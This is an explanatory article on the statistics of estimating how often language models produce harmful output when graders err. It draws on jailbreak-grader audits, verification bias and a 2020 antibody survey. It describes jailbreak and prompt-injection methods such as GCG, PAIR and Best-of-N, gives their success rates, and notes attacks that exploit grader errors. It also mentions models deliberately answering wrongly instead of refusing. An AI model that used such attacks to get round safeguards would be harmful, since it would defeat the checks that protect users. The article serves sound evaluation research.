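# Estimating how often AI models produce harmful output when there is no trustworthy answer key

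## What is being estimated and why the answer key is missing

Developers and outside researchers test the safety of language models by sending them requests the models should refuse, such as for a phishing email or a bomb recipe, and counting how often the answer is harmful. The result informs decisions about whether to release a model and whether a safeguard works. There are usually too many answers for people to read, so another program, often a language model itself, does most of the counting.

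Suppose the software marks 180 of the 1,000 responses in an evaluation as harmful. The model's true rate of harm may not be 18%, because some of the 180 may be harmless and some of the other 820 may be harmful. Without knowing how often the software makes each mistake, nobody can tell whether the true number of harmful responses is 40 or 300.

### The grader's two kinds of error

The *target model* is the model under test. The *grader* (many papers say "judge") is whatever decides whether a response is harmful, which can be a person, a trained classifier, a list of refusal phrases or a language model. The *harmful-output rate*, written θ, is the true share of responses, in a stated population of requests, that meet a stated definition of harm. The *flag rate*, written p, is the share that the grader labels harmful, here 0.18. Jailbreaks are prompts or other tricks meant to get round a model's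 refusals. Studies of them usually report an *attack success rate*, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which the grader scores the attack as having worked, and is normally a flag rate too.

Suppose for a moment that somebody knows the truth about all 1,000 responses, and that 100 of them are harmful:

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
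| Passed | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* (Se) is the probability that the grader flags a truly harmful response, here 90 out of 100, or 0.90. *Specificity* (Sp) is the probability that it passes a truly harmless one, here 810 out of 900, also 0.90. *Precision* is the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful, here 90 out of 180, or 0.50. Half of the flags are wrong, even though the grader is right 90% of the time on both kinds of response, because harmless responses outnumber harmful ones nine to one. *Youden's J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, here 0.80. A grader that flagged responses at random would have a J of zero, whatever share it flagged.

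A grader can flag a harmless response as harmful because of a crude error. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a request for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The target model answered with a warning to keep children away from it. The warning contained no stock refusal phrase, so a grader that looks for such phrases scored the attack as a success.

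### The flag-rate equation

Flags come from two places. A fraction θ of the responses is harmful, and the grader flags a share Se of those. The remaining 1 − θ is harmless, and the grader wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of those. Adding the two gives

p = θ·Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

With the numbers in the table, that is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the classical misclassification relationship. It has one known quantity on the left and three unknowns on the right, so many different situations produce the same 180 flags:

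| True rate θ | Se | Sp | Harmful and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Harmful but missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 36 | 144 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 140 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 180 | 0 | 120 |

A million responses would give a very precise estimate of p but would not rule out any of the four rows. Statisticians call a quantity *identified* when unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely, and flags alone do not identify θ.

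Rearranging the equation gives p = (1 − Sp) + J·θ, a straight line. For the grader in the first table, this is p = 0.10 + 0.80θ. A target model that never produced anything harmful would still have a flag rate of 10%, and a real improvement of five percentage points would show up as four. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue from this slope that J is the right measure for choosing a grader to compare models. They tried two graders on the same 1,000 labelled responses, 83 of which were real safety violations. The first caught 63 of the violations and also flagged 133 harmless responses; the second caught 47 and flagged 69 harmless ones. The flag rates were 19.6% and 11.6%, against a true rate of 8.3%. The first grader has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49), so it is the better one by this measure, even though its flag rate is much further from the true rate.

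The slope argument assumes that the grader errs at the same rates on every model, but its error rates may differ between models. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5, with a grader that is 80% accurate on each. The expected flag rates are 0.60 and 0.46, so one system appears safer even though the true rates are equal. The equation gives these flag rates if the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 on the first system, and 0.76 and 0.84 on the second.

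Gaps of this size occur in practice. *R-Judge* is a public set of 568 conversations between users and AI assistants, about 52.5% of which experts marked as posing a security risk. When *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) used a leading language model to grade the same conversations, the model flagged about 65.5%. Davis and colleagues kept the target's responses and the grading instructions fixed and changed only the grading model, and the reported success rate of one attack ranged from 6% to 88%. Even so, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), researchers routinely treat raw grader scores as estimates, without a correction or confidence interval.

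If we know Se and Sp, we can calculate θ from p with one line of algebra, as the 2020 antibody survey will illustrate. Measuring Se and Sp is harder because it usually requires a trusted reference. The reference and the grader both label the same responses, which form a *calibration set*.

### Why there may be no reference to check against

A *reference standard* is the best available method of deciding the true status of a case, though it can give wrong answers. In AI safety, there may be no reference standard, and what an evaluator can do then depends on why it is missing.

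Sometimes a correct answer is too hazardous to write down. To grade a model's synthesis route for a nerve agent, a grader would ideally compare it with a correct and complete route. But that reference route would itself be a set of weapon instructions, and it could leak from anyone who stored or handled it. Test designers therefore ask about related knowledge instead. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public multiple-choice test of knowledge adjacent to weapons work. Its makers filtered out sensitive material so that the test would not become a source of harmful information, as *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) explains. The score therefore measures adjacent knowledge rather than the ability to produce weapon instructions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the test's 408 chemistry questions, acknowledges that higher accuracy does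 not by itself demonstrate an operational ability to make chemical weapons.

In other cases the reference is missing because nobody has tested the answer. A response may list a dozen plausible steps for taking over a server. Whether they work is a matter of fact, but a grader that only reads the text has not established it. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, examined 322 multi-step responses from five jailbreak datasets and classified 94.7% of the underlying requests as requests for a procedure, which is useless if the steps are wrong. They also collected 154 responses in which models had deliberately given a wrong answer instead of refusing. Five existing grading methods scored between 57% and 96% of these as successful attacks, though Wu and colleagues did not confirm for each response that the answer was wrong.

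Their own grader splits a response into steps, checks each step by web search and then checks the order. It rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of sampled responses that three of four public benchmarks had counted as successes. This is good evidence that the older labels were too generous if success means giving instructions that work. It doesn't show how many of the rejected responses would have failed, because the new grader, though stricter, relies on web searches rather than trials. The difficulty also arises with material that isn't dangerous. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used software to grade instructions for common laboratory procedures, and concluded that the grader's accuracy still needed more rigorous study.

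The third possibility is that all the facts are known and competent people still disagree about whether the response is harmful. For an earlier comparison of jailbreaks, researchers drew up 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, ten of them under "Political Activities", and reported success rates above 0.80 in that category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten against OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly violate it in one case, would clearly not violate it in two, and was borderline in the other seven. One of the borderline requests was for persuasive scripts for calling constituents during a campaign. The policy prohibited campaign materials "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics", and the target model, Llama 3, had produced a generic template with blanks for the candidate's name and office. Whether that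 is a violation depends on how one reads the policy, which no laboratory result could settle.

When the answer is hazardous or untested, there is still a true number of working answers, even though the evaluator can't see it. In a contested case, where the definition itself is in dispute, each defensible definition has its own θ, so someone has to choose a definition before estimating θ. Human labels don't remove the need for that choice. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports the "agreement" of graders with human annotations and avoids the word "correctness" because the annotations may contain noise. Any sensitivity computed from such labels measures how often a grader flags what those annotators considered harmful.

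### A rate of what?

A result such as "18% harmful" is incomplete even if the grader made no mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate estimates an underlying probability, and that two such rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are. To define what it is estimating, a study has to specify the population of requests, the criterion for success, the test conditions, and the rule for combining several attempts into one verdict.

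The population of requests matters because some requests are harder to refuse than others. If a model complies with more of the "adult content" requests in a dataset than of the "hate" requests, it may be weaker on adult content, or the adult content requests in that dataset may be harder to refuse. The comparison makes more sense if both sets are samples of what users actually send. The same model can also have different rates under different conditions. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where standing instructions include safety guidance, than through the programming interface without those instructions.

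Wu and colleagues describe criteria ranging from mere non-refusal to correct, complete and executable instructions. Many studies don't say which criterion they use. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its faults. Twenty-three gave no definition of harm, and only five developed their own. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or let the grader decide what counted as harmful.

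The rule for combining attempts can change the estimated rate more than anything else. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. A *one-shot* rate is the share of single attempts that succeed, meaning that they produce a harmful answer. A *best-of-many* rate counts a request as a success if any of K attempts succeeds. If a request has a probability q of succeeding on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)^K. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, the one-shot and best-of-50 rates are both 0.20. If each of the 100 requests instead has a 0.20 probability of succeeding on each independent attempt, the one-shot rate is still 0.20, but the best-of-50 rate is almost 1.

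Chouldechova and colleagues found published work that compares success rates based on different numbers of attempts. A 2023 paper reported that its attack, which varies the settings for random sampling, succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for GCG, an attack that appends a computed string of characters to the request. The 89% was measured with 392 responses per request, and the 31% with one. If each attempt at a request had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts would succeed 98% of the time.

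They then reran parts of this work. On 100 requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 under almost every sampling setting, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the sampling became more random. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it raised the chance of success for others from practically zero to slightly above it, which is enough to produce a success when there are dozens of tries. In another experiment, they sent the 160 policy requests, unmodified, to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a very random setting. When they counted a request as successful if any of its 50 responses succeeded, the success rate was 0.83.

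The 0.2 and the 0.83 come from different requests and different models, so resampling doesn't explain the whole gap. It is fairer to compare the 0.83 with the one-shot rate of 0.31 that the earlier study published for the same 160 requests and the same model, though with a different grader. The best jailbreak in that study reached 0.88, so asking the plain question 50 times did nearly as well, allowing again for the different grader.

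Some developers now publish both a single-attempt success rate and a rate over many attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 documentation for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, showed that in one setting without safeguards, prompt injection (hiding hostile instructions in material the model reads) succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some targets must have been much harder than others. The single-attempt rate is suited to questions about ordinary use, and the 200-attempt rate to questions about a persistent attacker.

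The flag-rate equation describes single responses, but grader errors accumulate over repeated attempts in the same way. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its mistakes are independent, it has a 39% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless responses to the same request. A best-of-50 rule would then record a successful attack.

### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with missing answer keys for decades. They assess a new test by giving it to patients alongside a reference test, ideally a *gold standard* with 100% sensitivity and specificity. Often no such standard exists, or it is too invasive or expensive to use on everyone. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on how to evaluate tests in these cases.

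If the reference is imperfect but its error rates are known, researchers can use algebra to remove their effect from the new test's apparent accuracy. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published the corresponding correction for estimates of disease prevalence. If the error rates are not known, researchers can combine several imperfect tests, either by applying a fixed rule or by having a panel of experts review the results. *Latent class models* also use several tests, but infer the unobserved true status from the pattern of results. They require an assumption about whether the tests tend to make the same mistakes, and Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different assumptions fitted the data equally well but gave different estimates of sensitivity.

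The largest group in the review by far, 51 statistical methods, is for studies that applied a gold standard to only some of the patients. Judging the new test on those patients alone can bias the estimate of its accuracy, particularly when the test's result determined which patients received the gold standard.

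## A human audit of jailbreak graders that checked only flagged responses

People who check an AI grader often read only the responses it flagged, much as doctors often order the reference test only for patients whose first test was positive. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) took this approach, collecting 6,642 human labels for responses to jailbreaks, and concluded that automated graders do only slightly better than a coin flip on average. The labels provide information about the first grader's false alarms, but not about the harm it missed. Checking only flagged responses also changes what the coin-flip figure means.

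### The audit

Schwinn and colleagues drew 100 requests at random from the 400 in the test set of HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They sent them to four models with downloadable weights: Google's Gemma 3 in two sizes (1 and 27 billion parameters), Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. They left out commercial models, partly because submitting harmful requests for grading often led to account suspensions. Each model faced five attacks, which differ in how much they rely on a grader while the attack is running:

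| Attack | What it does | Use of a grader during the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompting | Sends the request unchanged, with repeated sampling | None |
| GCG | Appends a computed string that makes an agreeable answer likelier | None |
| PAIR | Has a second language model keep rewriting the request | None, as the audit classifies it |
| Best-of-N | Sends many copies with random changes to the characters | Picks the response most likely to be harmful |
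| GCG-REINFORCE | Computes a string, as GCG does | Its scores steer the search |

Best-of-N alone makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, far too many for people to read. So an automated grader called StrongREJECT first scored every response from 0 to 1, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5. Most of the rest were refusals. Schwinn and colleagues reasoned that labelling refusals would use up the budget and reveal few disagreements.

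The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and paid for another 4,272 labels through Labelbox, a commercial service, whose workers first had to pass a ten-question quiz. The researchers reviewed 90 of the workers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. The scale ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and any score of 3 (partial compliance, with significant caveats or gaps) or higher counted as harmful. Labellers judged whether the model had complied, not whether its instructions would work, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful.

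The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses, "78%", and 5,205 harmless ones, "22%". These counts and percentages don't match, since 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The percentages are probably swapped. Schwinn and colleagues also report that the number of responses falls from level 1 to level 5, so the harmful levels, 3 to 5, can hold at most 60% of the total, not 78%. This is an inference from their description, not a recount of the released labels. If it is right, StrongREJECT had a precision of only 22% on these responses, meaning nearly four out of five of its flags were false.

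Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other graders: LlamaGuard-3, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and HarmBench's trained classifier. They cut the data to 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every pair of model and attack, so that guessing would score 50%. They report an average accuracy of 57% in one passage of the paper and 53% in another. On direct prompts, the HarmBench classifier correctly graded 45% of the responses from Llama and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model.

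A badly placed cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless" doesn't explain this. On Llama's responses, JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. This measure doesn't depend on any cut-off, and chance would give 50%.

Schwinn and colleagues also checked whether graders are right when they agree. They scored agreement as one minus the entropy of the verdicts. With four graders, this score is 1 if all agree, about 0.19 if one dissents and 0 if they split evenly. On several of the 100 requests, average agreement was close to 1 but the graders mostly contradicted the human labels. The graders' averaged scores didn't clearly correlate with the human ratings either. An evaluator therefore can't substitute unanimous graders for a reference standard.

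The audit also found that graders tended to be wrong about the same responses. Three of the four graders were right only 17% to 30% of the time on responses that the other three had all misjudged, compared with 51% to 59% overall. Some of that drop would occur even if the graders erred independently. Suppose each grader flags 80% of harmful responses and 70% of harmless ones, so that it is right 55% of the time on balanced data. Nearly all the responses that three graders get wrong will be harmless, and the fourth will be right about only 31% of them. Separating a shared tendency to over-flag from shared mistakes on particular responses requires measuring the dependence between graders separately for harmful and harmless responses.

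Schwinn and colleagues propose ReliableBench as a remedy. It consists of the 41 requests on which the graders were most accurate, and average accuracy on them is 70%. Part of that gain comes from the selection itself, because they chose the requests by the same accuracy they then report. Dropping the other 59 requests also changes the population, so a harmful-output rate measured on the 41 is no longer a rate for HarmBench.

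### What the filter does to the accuracy figures

Most responses in an ordinary evaluation are easy to grade because they are plain refusals. StrongREJECT had removed most of these before the other four graders were tested against human labels, so those graders look worse than they would over a whole evaluation.

Suppose a first grader flags 500 of 10,000 responses. People read all 500 and find 110 harmful (22%, as in the audit) and 390 harmless. A second grader wrongly flags 300 of those 390, but only 1% of the harmless responses that the first grader passed. The second grader's specificity is then 23% (90 out of 390) on the responses that the first grader flagged, but about 96% on all the harmless responses.

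An accuracy of 57% on balanced data corresponds to a Youden's J of 0.14, so a second grader adds very little information once StrongREJECT has flagged a response. Evaluators shouldn't expect much from using these four graders to clean up another grader's flags. This finding is narrower than the claim in the paper's title, which likens the graders to a coin flip, and it doesn't show how well they separate harmful from harmless responses in an unfiltered set.

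Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explain it with a hypothetical example of a cancer scan. Of 500 people screened, 100 have an abnormal scan, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the people biopsied, the scan was abnormal for 50 of the 55 with cancer (91% sensitivity) and normal for 35 of the 60 without it (58% specificity).

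The scan is specific but not very sensitive. These figures suggest the reverse because people with normal scans are badly under-represented. If five of the 40 biopsies in that group found cancer, the full 400 should contain about 50 cancers. Scaling up the abnormal group in the same way gives about 67 cancers. The scan's sensitivity is then 67 out of 117, or 57%, and its specificity is 91%.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that verifying only positive cases, a form of verification bias, makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. The audit would be an extreme case if it were used to assess StrongREJECT itself. It contains no responses that StrongREJECT passed, so a naive calculation would give a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 medical studies from 1976 to 1980 in which 26% had verification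 bias that their authors hadn't recognised.

### Multiplying by precision

Checking only flagged responses need not bias precision, because precision concerns only those responses. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, this holds if researchers choose which patients to verify by the test result alone. If they also use other information about the patient, precision can be biased too. Schwinn and colleagues labelled at least 105 responses for every pair of attack and model, so the overall 22% depends on how many responses came from each pair. Precision should therefore be estimated separately for each attack.

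The paper corrects each attack's reported success rate by multiplying it by the attack's precision. An attack with a reported success rate of 80% and a precision of 0.22 would drop to 17.6%. In the case the paper highlights, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. This is strong evidence that rankings of attacks can depend on false flags.

For single responses, flag rate times precision is the share of all responses that are both flagged and harmful. This share is θ·Se, where θ is the harmful-output rate and Se is the grader's sensitivity. In the example of 10,000 responses, it is 0.05 × 0.22, or 1.1%. It equals θ only if the grader catches every harmful response, and otherwise it is too low. Calculating θ from it requires the sensitivity, which nobody can estimate from flagged responses alone.

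### Labelling some of the unflagged responses

The remedy that Begg and Greenes proposed is the scaling-up that corrected the cancer scan. For a grader, evaluators can plan for it by having people label a random sample of the unflagged responses as well. Suppose they label 300 of the 9,500 unflagged responses and find three harmful. That is 1%, which implies about 95 harmful responses among the 9,500:

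| | All responses | Labelled | Harmful among labelled | Estimated harmful in all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 110 | 110 |
| Unflagged | 9,500 | 300 | 3 | 95 |
| Total | 10,000 | 800 | 113 | 205 |

The estimated rate is 2.05%, nearly twice the 1.1% obtained from flagged responses alone. The grader's estimated sensitivity is 110 out of 205, or 54%. Without the scaling, it would have been 110 out of 113, or 97%.

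The Begg–Greenes method allows different sampling rates for flagged and unflagged responses, but the sampling within each group has to be random. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, calls random selection "not optional" for a related family of corrections. If auditors picked the 300 unflagged responses that looked most suspicious, they would find more harm than in a random sample of 300, and scaling up that rate would exaggerate the total.

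The method also works for several tests at once, and *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes it for three screening tests. The audit's five graders could produce 32 patterns of verdicts. People would label a random sample of the responses with each pattern that occurs, and the evaluator would scale each sample up to the total number of responses with that pattern. This would give the accuracy of all five graders over the whole evaluation, although some patterns would be rare.

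Its weakness is that the result depends heavily on a few missed cases. If 3 responses in a sample of 300 are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 0.2% to 2.9%, so the number missed could be anywhere from 20 to 275, and the overall rate anywhere from 1.3% to 3.8%. Even finding no harmful responses in the sample wouldn't rule out 90 missed ones. Cronin and Vickers show the same problem in the cancer example, where the corrected sensitivity is 77% with two missed cancers among the 40 biopsies, 87% with one, and 100% with none. They also found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because none of the verified negatives had the disease. A single missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

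Labelling unflagged responses wastes money if the aim is to collect examples of false alarms, but not if the aim is to estimate θ, because most of the uncertainty comes from those responses. With 800 labels in the example, the estimate is most precise when roughly 145 go to flagged responses and 655 to unflagged ones. That split gives a standard error of just under 0.4 of a percentage point, compared with about 0.54 when all 500 flagged responses and 300 unflagged ones are labelled. The evaluator would have to guess the two rates in advance to find the best split, but even a rough guess would move labels towards the unflagged group.

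### False flags over many attempts

Under a best-of-many rule, every attempt adds another chance of a false flag. If a grader has a specificity of 0.99 and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 100 harmless responses is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. At 10,000 attempts, the maximum for Best-of-N in the audit, a specificity of 0.9999 gives the same 63%. To keep the chance of a false success below 5% over that many attempts, the grader could make only about five errors per million harmless responses.

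Real errors aren't independent. If they cluster on a few requests, those requests will almost always produce a false success, and the others will do so less often than the formula implies. The errors can also be crude. Chouldechova and colleagues mention that the grader in one earlier study flagged responses that contained only an end-of-text marker, until the researchers filtered them out.

Multiplying by the grader's precision is a poor way to correct a success rate measured over many attempts. Suppose one response in 1,000 is truly harmful and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. Over 100 independent attempts, the grader flags at least one response 67% of the time. Its precision is about 8%, so the corrected success rate is 67% × 8%, or about 5.5%. But the chance that at least one of the 100 responses is harmful is 9.5%. The corrected rate estimates how often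 the first flagged response is harmful, so it leaves out harmful responses that come later or that the grader misses.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per request before calling an attack successful. At a precision of 22%, a flagged response has a 22% chance of being harmful. If errors are independent, five flagged responses have a 71% chance of including at least one harmful response, and it takes about a dozen to reach 95%. Flagged responses to the same request probably resemble each other, so the number needed could be much higher. Having a person read the responses would be faster.

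Attacks that use a grader to choose or steer their attempts make this worse. They keep whatever scores highest, whether the score comes from real harm or from a feature that the grader mistakes for harm. When the target model rarely complies, the mistake may be much easier to trigger than real harm. This can happen even if an attack wasn't designed to exploit the grader's weaknesses, and Schwinn and colleagues stress that none of the attacks they tested was designed to do so.

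Their direct evidence for it is suggestive. On Llama's responses, JailJudge did best against GCG (64%) and worst against GCG-REINFORCE (48%), which, unlike GCG, uses a grader's scores to guide the search. They also followed several attacks during optimisation and found that human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat. They take this as a sign that attacks break down refusals without making the content more harmful. But here too, people rated only flagged responses, so the ratings could stay flat even if an attack produced many more harmful responses as it went on, as long as the number of flagged responses rose in proportion.

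Choosing an attack's best response with one grader and scoring it with another is a sensible precaution, but it may not help much if the two graders are alike. The 2023 attack that drew 392 responses per request chose the best one with a separate scorer, trained in the same way as the final grader but on different data. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the attack with 49 responses per setting, using the final grader to choose the response raised the success rate only modestly. Either most of the successes were real or the two graders make the same mistakes, and we can't tell which without human labels.

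### A sample with both kinds of error

To measure sensitivity as well as precision, people have to label responses whatever the grader makes of them. HarmBench's makers had done this for 596 responses, with three annotators each, in order to validate their classifier. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, reused these labels to compare that classifier with three small general-purpose language models that received a short grading instruction. By majority vote of the annotators, 270 of the 596 responses were harmful, a rate of 45.3%. The counts below follow from Gao's published precision and recall (another name for sensitivity):

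| Grader | Flagged | Flag rate | Precision | Recall | Flag rate × precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench classifier | 315 | 52.9% | 0.835 | 0.974 | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 216 | 36.2% | 0.810 | 0.648 | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 8.4% | 0.940 | 0.174 | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 3.0% | 0.889 | 0.059 | 2.7% |

Multiplying the flagged rate by precision works well for the classifier, which misses almost no harmful responses, but makes the estimate worse for the other three graders. For example, 94% of the responses Qwen2.5-7B flags are harmful, so an audit of only flagged responses would make it look excellent, yet it misses more than four-fifths of the harmful responses. Gao notes that correcting for precision can't make up for low recall, but still recommends that every paper report the precision-corrected rate. That rate is safe to report only alongside recall, which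 Gao also asks for.

Gao didn't tune the instructions given to the general models, so some of the missed harm may be due to the wording. The classifier had an advantage because HarmBench's makers had built the dataset to validate it. Gao also added harmless framing around harmful responses without altering the harmful text. This changed many of the general models' verdicts but few of the classifier's, so a grader's recall can also depend on how a target model presents its answers.

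The HarmBench classifier, used in both studies, correctly judged 90% of Gao's responses but only between 45% and 58% of the responses to direct prompts from the two models in the audit. The StrongREJECT filter probably accounts for much of the difference, but the audit also used different target models and its own definition of harm. The mix of harmful and harmless responses was nearly even in both studies, so it doesn't explain the difference. A random sample of unflagged responses from the audit's attacks would help show how much the filter contributed.

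All of these graders are old or small by late 2026 standards. *BARC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents take unsafe actions during ordinary tasks, used OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader. Its verdicts matched the majority of three human reviewers on 90.0% of 300 attempts, while pairs of reviewers agreed 93.3% of the time. This task differs from grading jailbreaks because the grader had a rubric written for each task. The reviewers also saw the grader's verdicts before giving their own, which may have pulled them towards agreement. The 90% figure doesn't establish the grader's sensitivity either, because if one attempt in ten were unsafe, a grader that called every attempt safe would also be right 90% of the time.

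## A 2020 antibody survey and the correction of low rates

Once people have labelled both harmful and harmless responses, an evaluator can estimate a grader's sensitivity and specificity and use them to calculate the true rate from the flag rate. This correction is reliable when harm is common but can fail completely when harm is rare. A Stanford team faced this problem in April 2020 when it tried to estimate how many people in a Californian county had been infected with COVID-19.

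### Fifty positives among 3,330 people

*COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues, 2020) describes the survey. The team recruited residents through Facebook advertisements and tested 3,330 adults and children for antibodies, which indicate a past or current infection. Fifty people (1.5%) tested positive.

The evidence on the test's specificity came from blood taken before the pandemic, which could not contain antibodies to the new virus. The manufacturer had tested 371 such samples, 369 of them correctly negative, and the Stanford team added 30 more, all negative. Together that is 399 out of 401, a specificity of 99.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.3% to 99.9%. For sensitivity, the test had detected 103 of 122 known infections, or 84%. (The preprint prints 80.3% for the pooled sensitivity, but its own counts give 84.4%,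 and so does its pooled estimate of prevalence.)

A specificity of 99.5% implies about 17 false positives among 3,330 uninfected people. At 98.3%, the lower end of the interval, there would be about 57, more than the total number of positives in the survey.

Bendavid and colleagues nevertheless estimated that between 2.49% and 4.16% of the county had been infected, or 48,000 to 81,000 people, which was 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. This implied that the virus killed only 0.12% to 0.2% of those infected, well below the 0.5% to 1% that other researchers had estimated from areas with outbreaks. Bendavid and colleagues did warn that their estimate of the infection rate would drop below 1% if the test's specificity were less than 97.9%.

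### Deriving the correction

The flag-rate equation, p = (1 − Sp) + J·θ, applies to an antibody test as well as to a grader. Subtracting 1 − Sp from both sides removes the false positives expected if nobody were infected. Dividing by J, which is Se + Sp − 1, then gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). With the survey's raw counts, it gives (0.0150 + 0.9950 − 1)/(0.8443 + 0.9950 − 1), or about 1.2%.

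Dividing by J also magnifies any error in the numerator. If J is 0.5, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate becomes an error of two points in θ. Variance is measured in squared units, so it grows as 1/J². A J of 0.8 multiplies the variance by about 1.6, a J of 0.5 by 4, and a J of 0.14, the average for the four graders in the jailbreak audit, by 51. At J = 0 the formula cannot estimate θ, because the flag rate is the same whatever the true rate.

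Usually Se and Sp are estimates too. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance for that case:

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁]/J²

Here n is the number of people or responses in the main sample, m₀ is the number of known negatives used to measure specificity, and m₁ is the number of known positives used to measure sensitivity. The factors (1 − θ)² for specificity and θ² for sensitivity appear because an error of one point in Sp moves the estimate by (1 − θ)/J points, while an error of one point in Se moves it by θ/J points. When θ is close to zero, the factor for specificity is close to 1 and the factor for sensitivity is close to 0, so sensitivity hardly affects the uncertainty.

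In the Santa Clara data, the 401 known negatives account for 72% of the variance, the 3,330 people in the survey for 27%, and the 122 known positives for 1%. Testing another 10,000 residents would have reduced the variance much less than testing another 1,000 known negatives. Edwards and colleagues give a more extreme example from an HIV survey of pregnant women in East Africa. The rapid test was positive for 5.3% of the women, and the corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the estimate of specificity came from only 32 people.

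### An interval for small counts

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.2% to 2.1% for the Santa Clara counts. This interval is unreliable when the calibration set contains only a few errors. For example, the 30 samples tested at Stanford produced no false positives, so those samples alone give an estimated specificity of 100%, and the variance formula assigns that estimate no uncertainty.

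Lang and Reiczigel published a better method for calculating the interval in 2014. It first adds one correct and one incorrect result to both the known negatives and the known positives. For example, 30 out of 30 becomes 31 out of 32, and 399 out of 401 becomes 400 out of 403. It also adds about two positives and two negatives to the main sample, shifts the centre of the interval slightly, and cuts off anything below 0% or above 100%. With this method, the Santa Clara interval runs from 0% to 2.1%.

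### The criticism and the revision

The preprint's intervals were too narrow even by its own figures. Bendavid and colleagues first weighted the sample to match the county by postal code, sex and ethnicity, which raised the positive rate from 1.5% to 2.81%. The 95% interval was 1.45% to 4.16% after they allowed for members of the same household being tested together. They then corrected for the test's errors using the pooled data, which narrowed the interval to 2.01% to 3.49%. It should have widened, because the correction added a second source of uncertainty.

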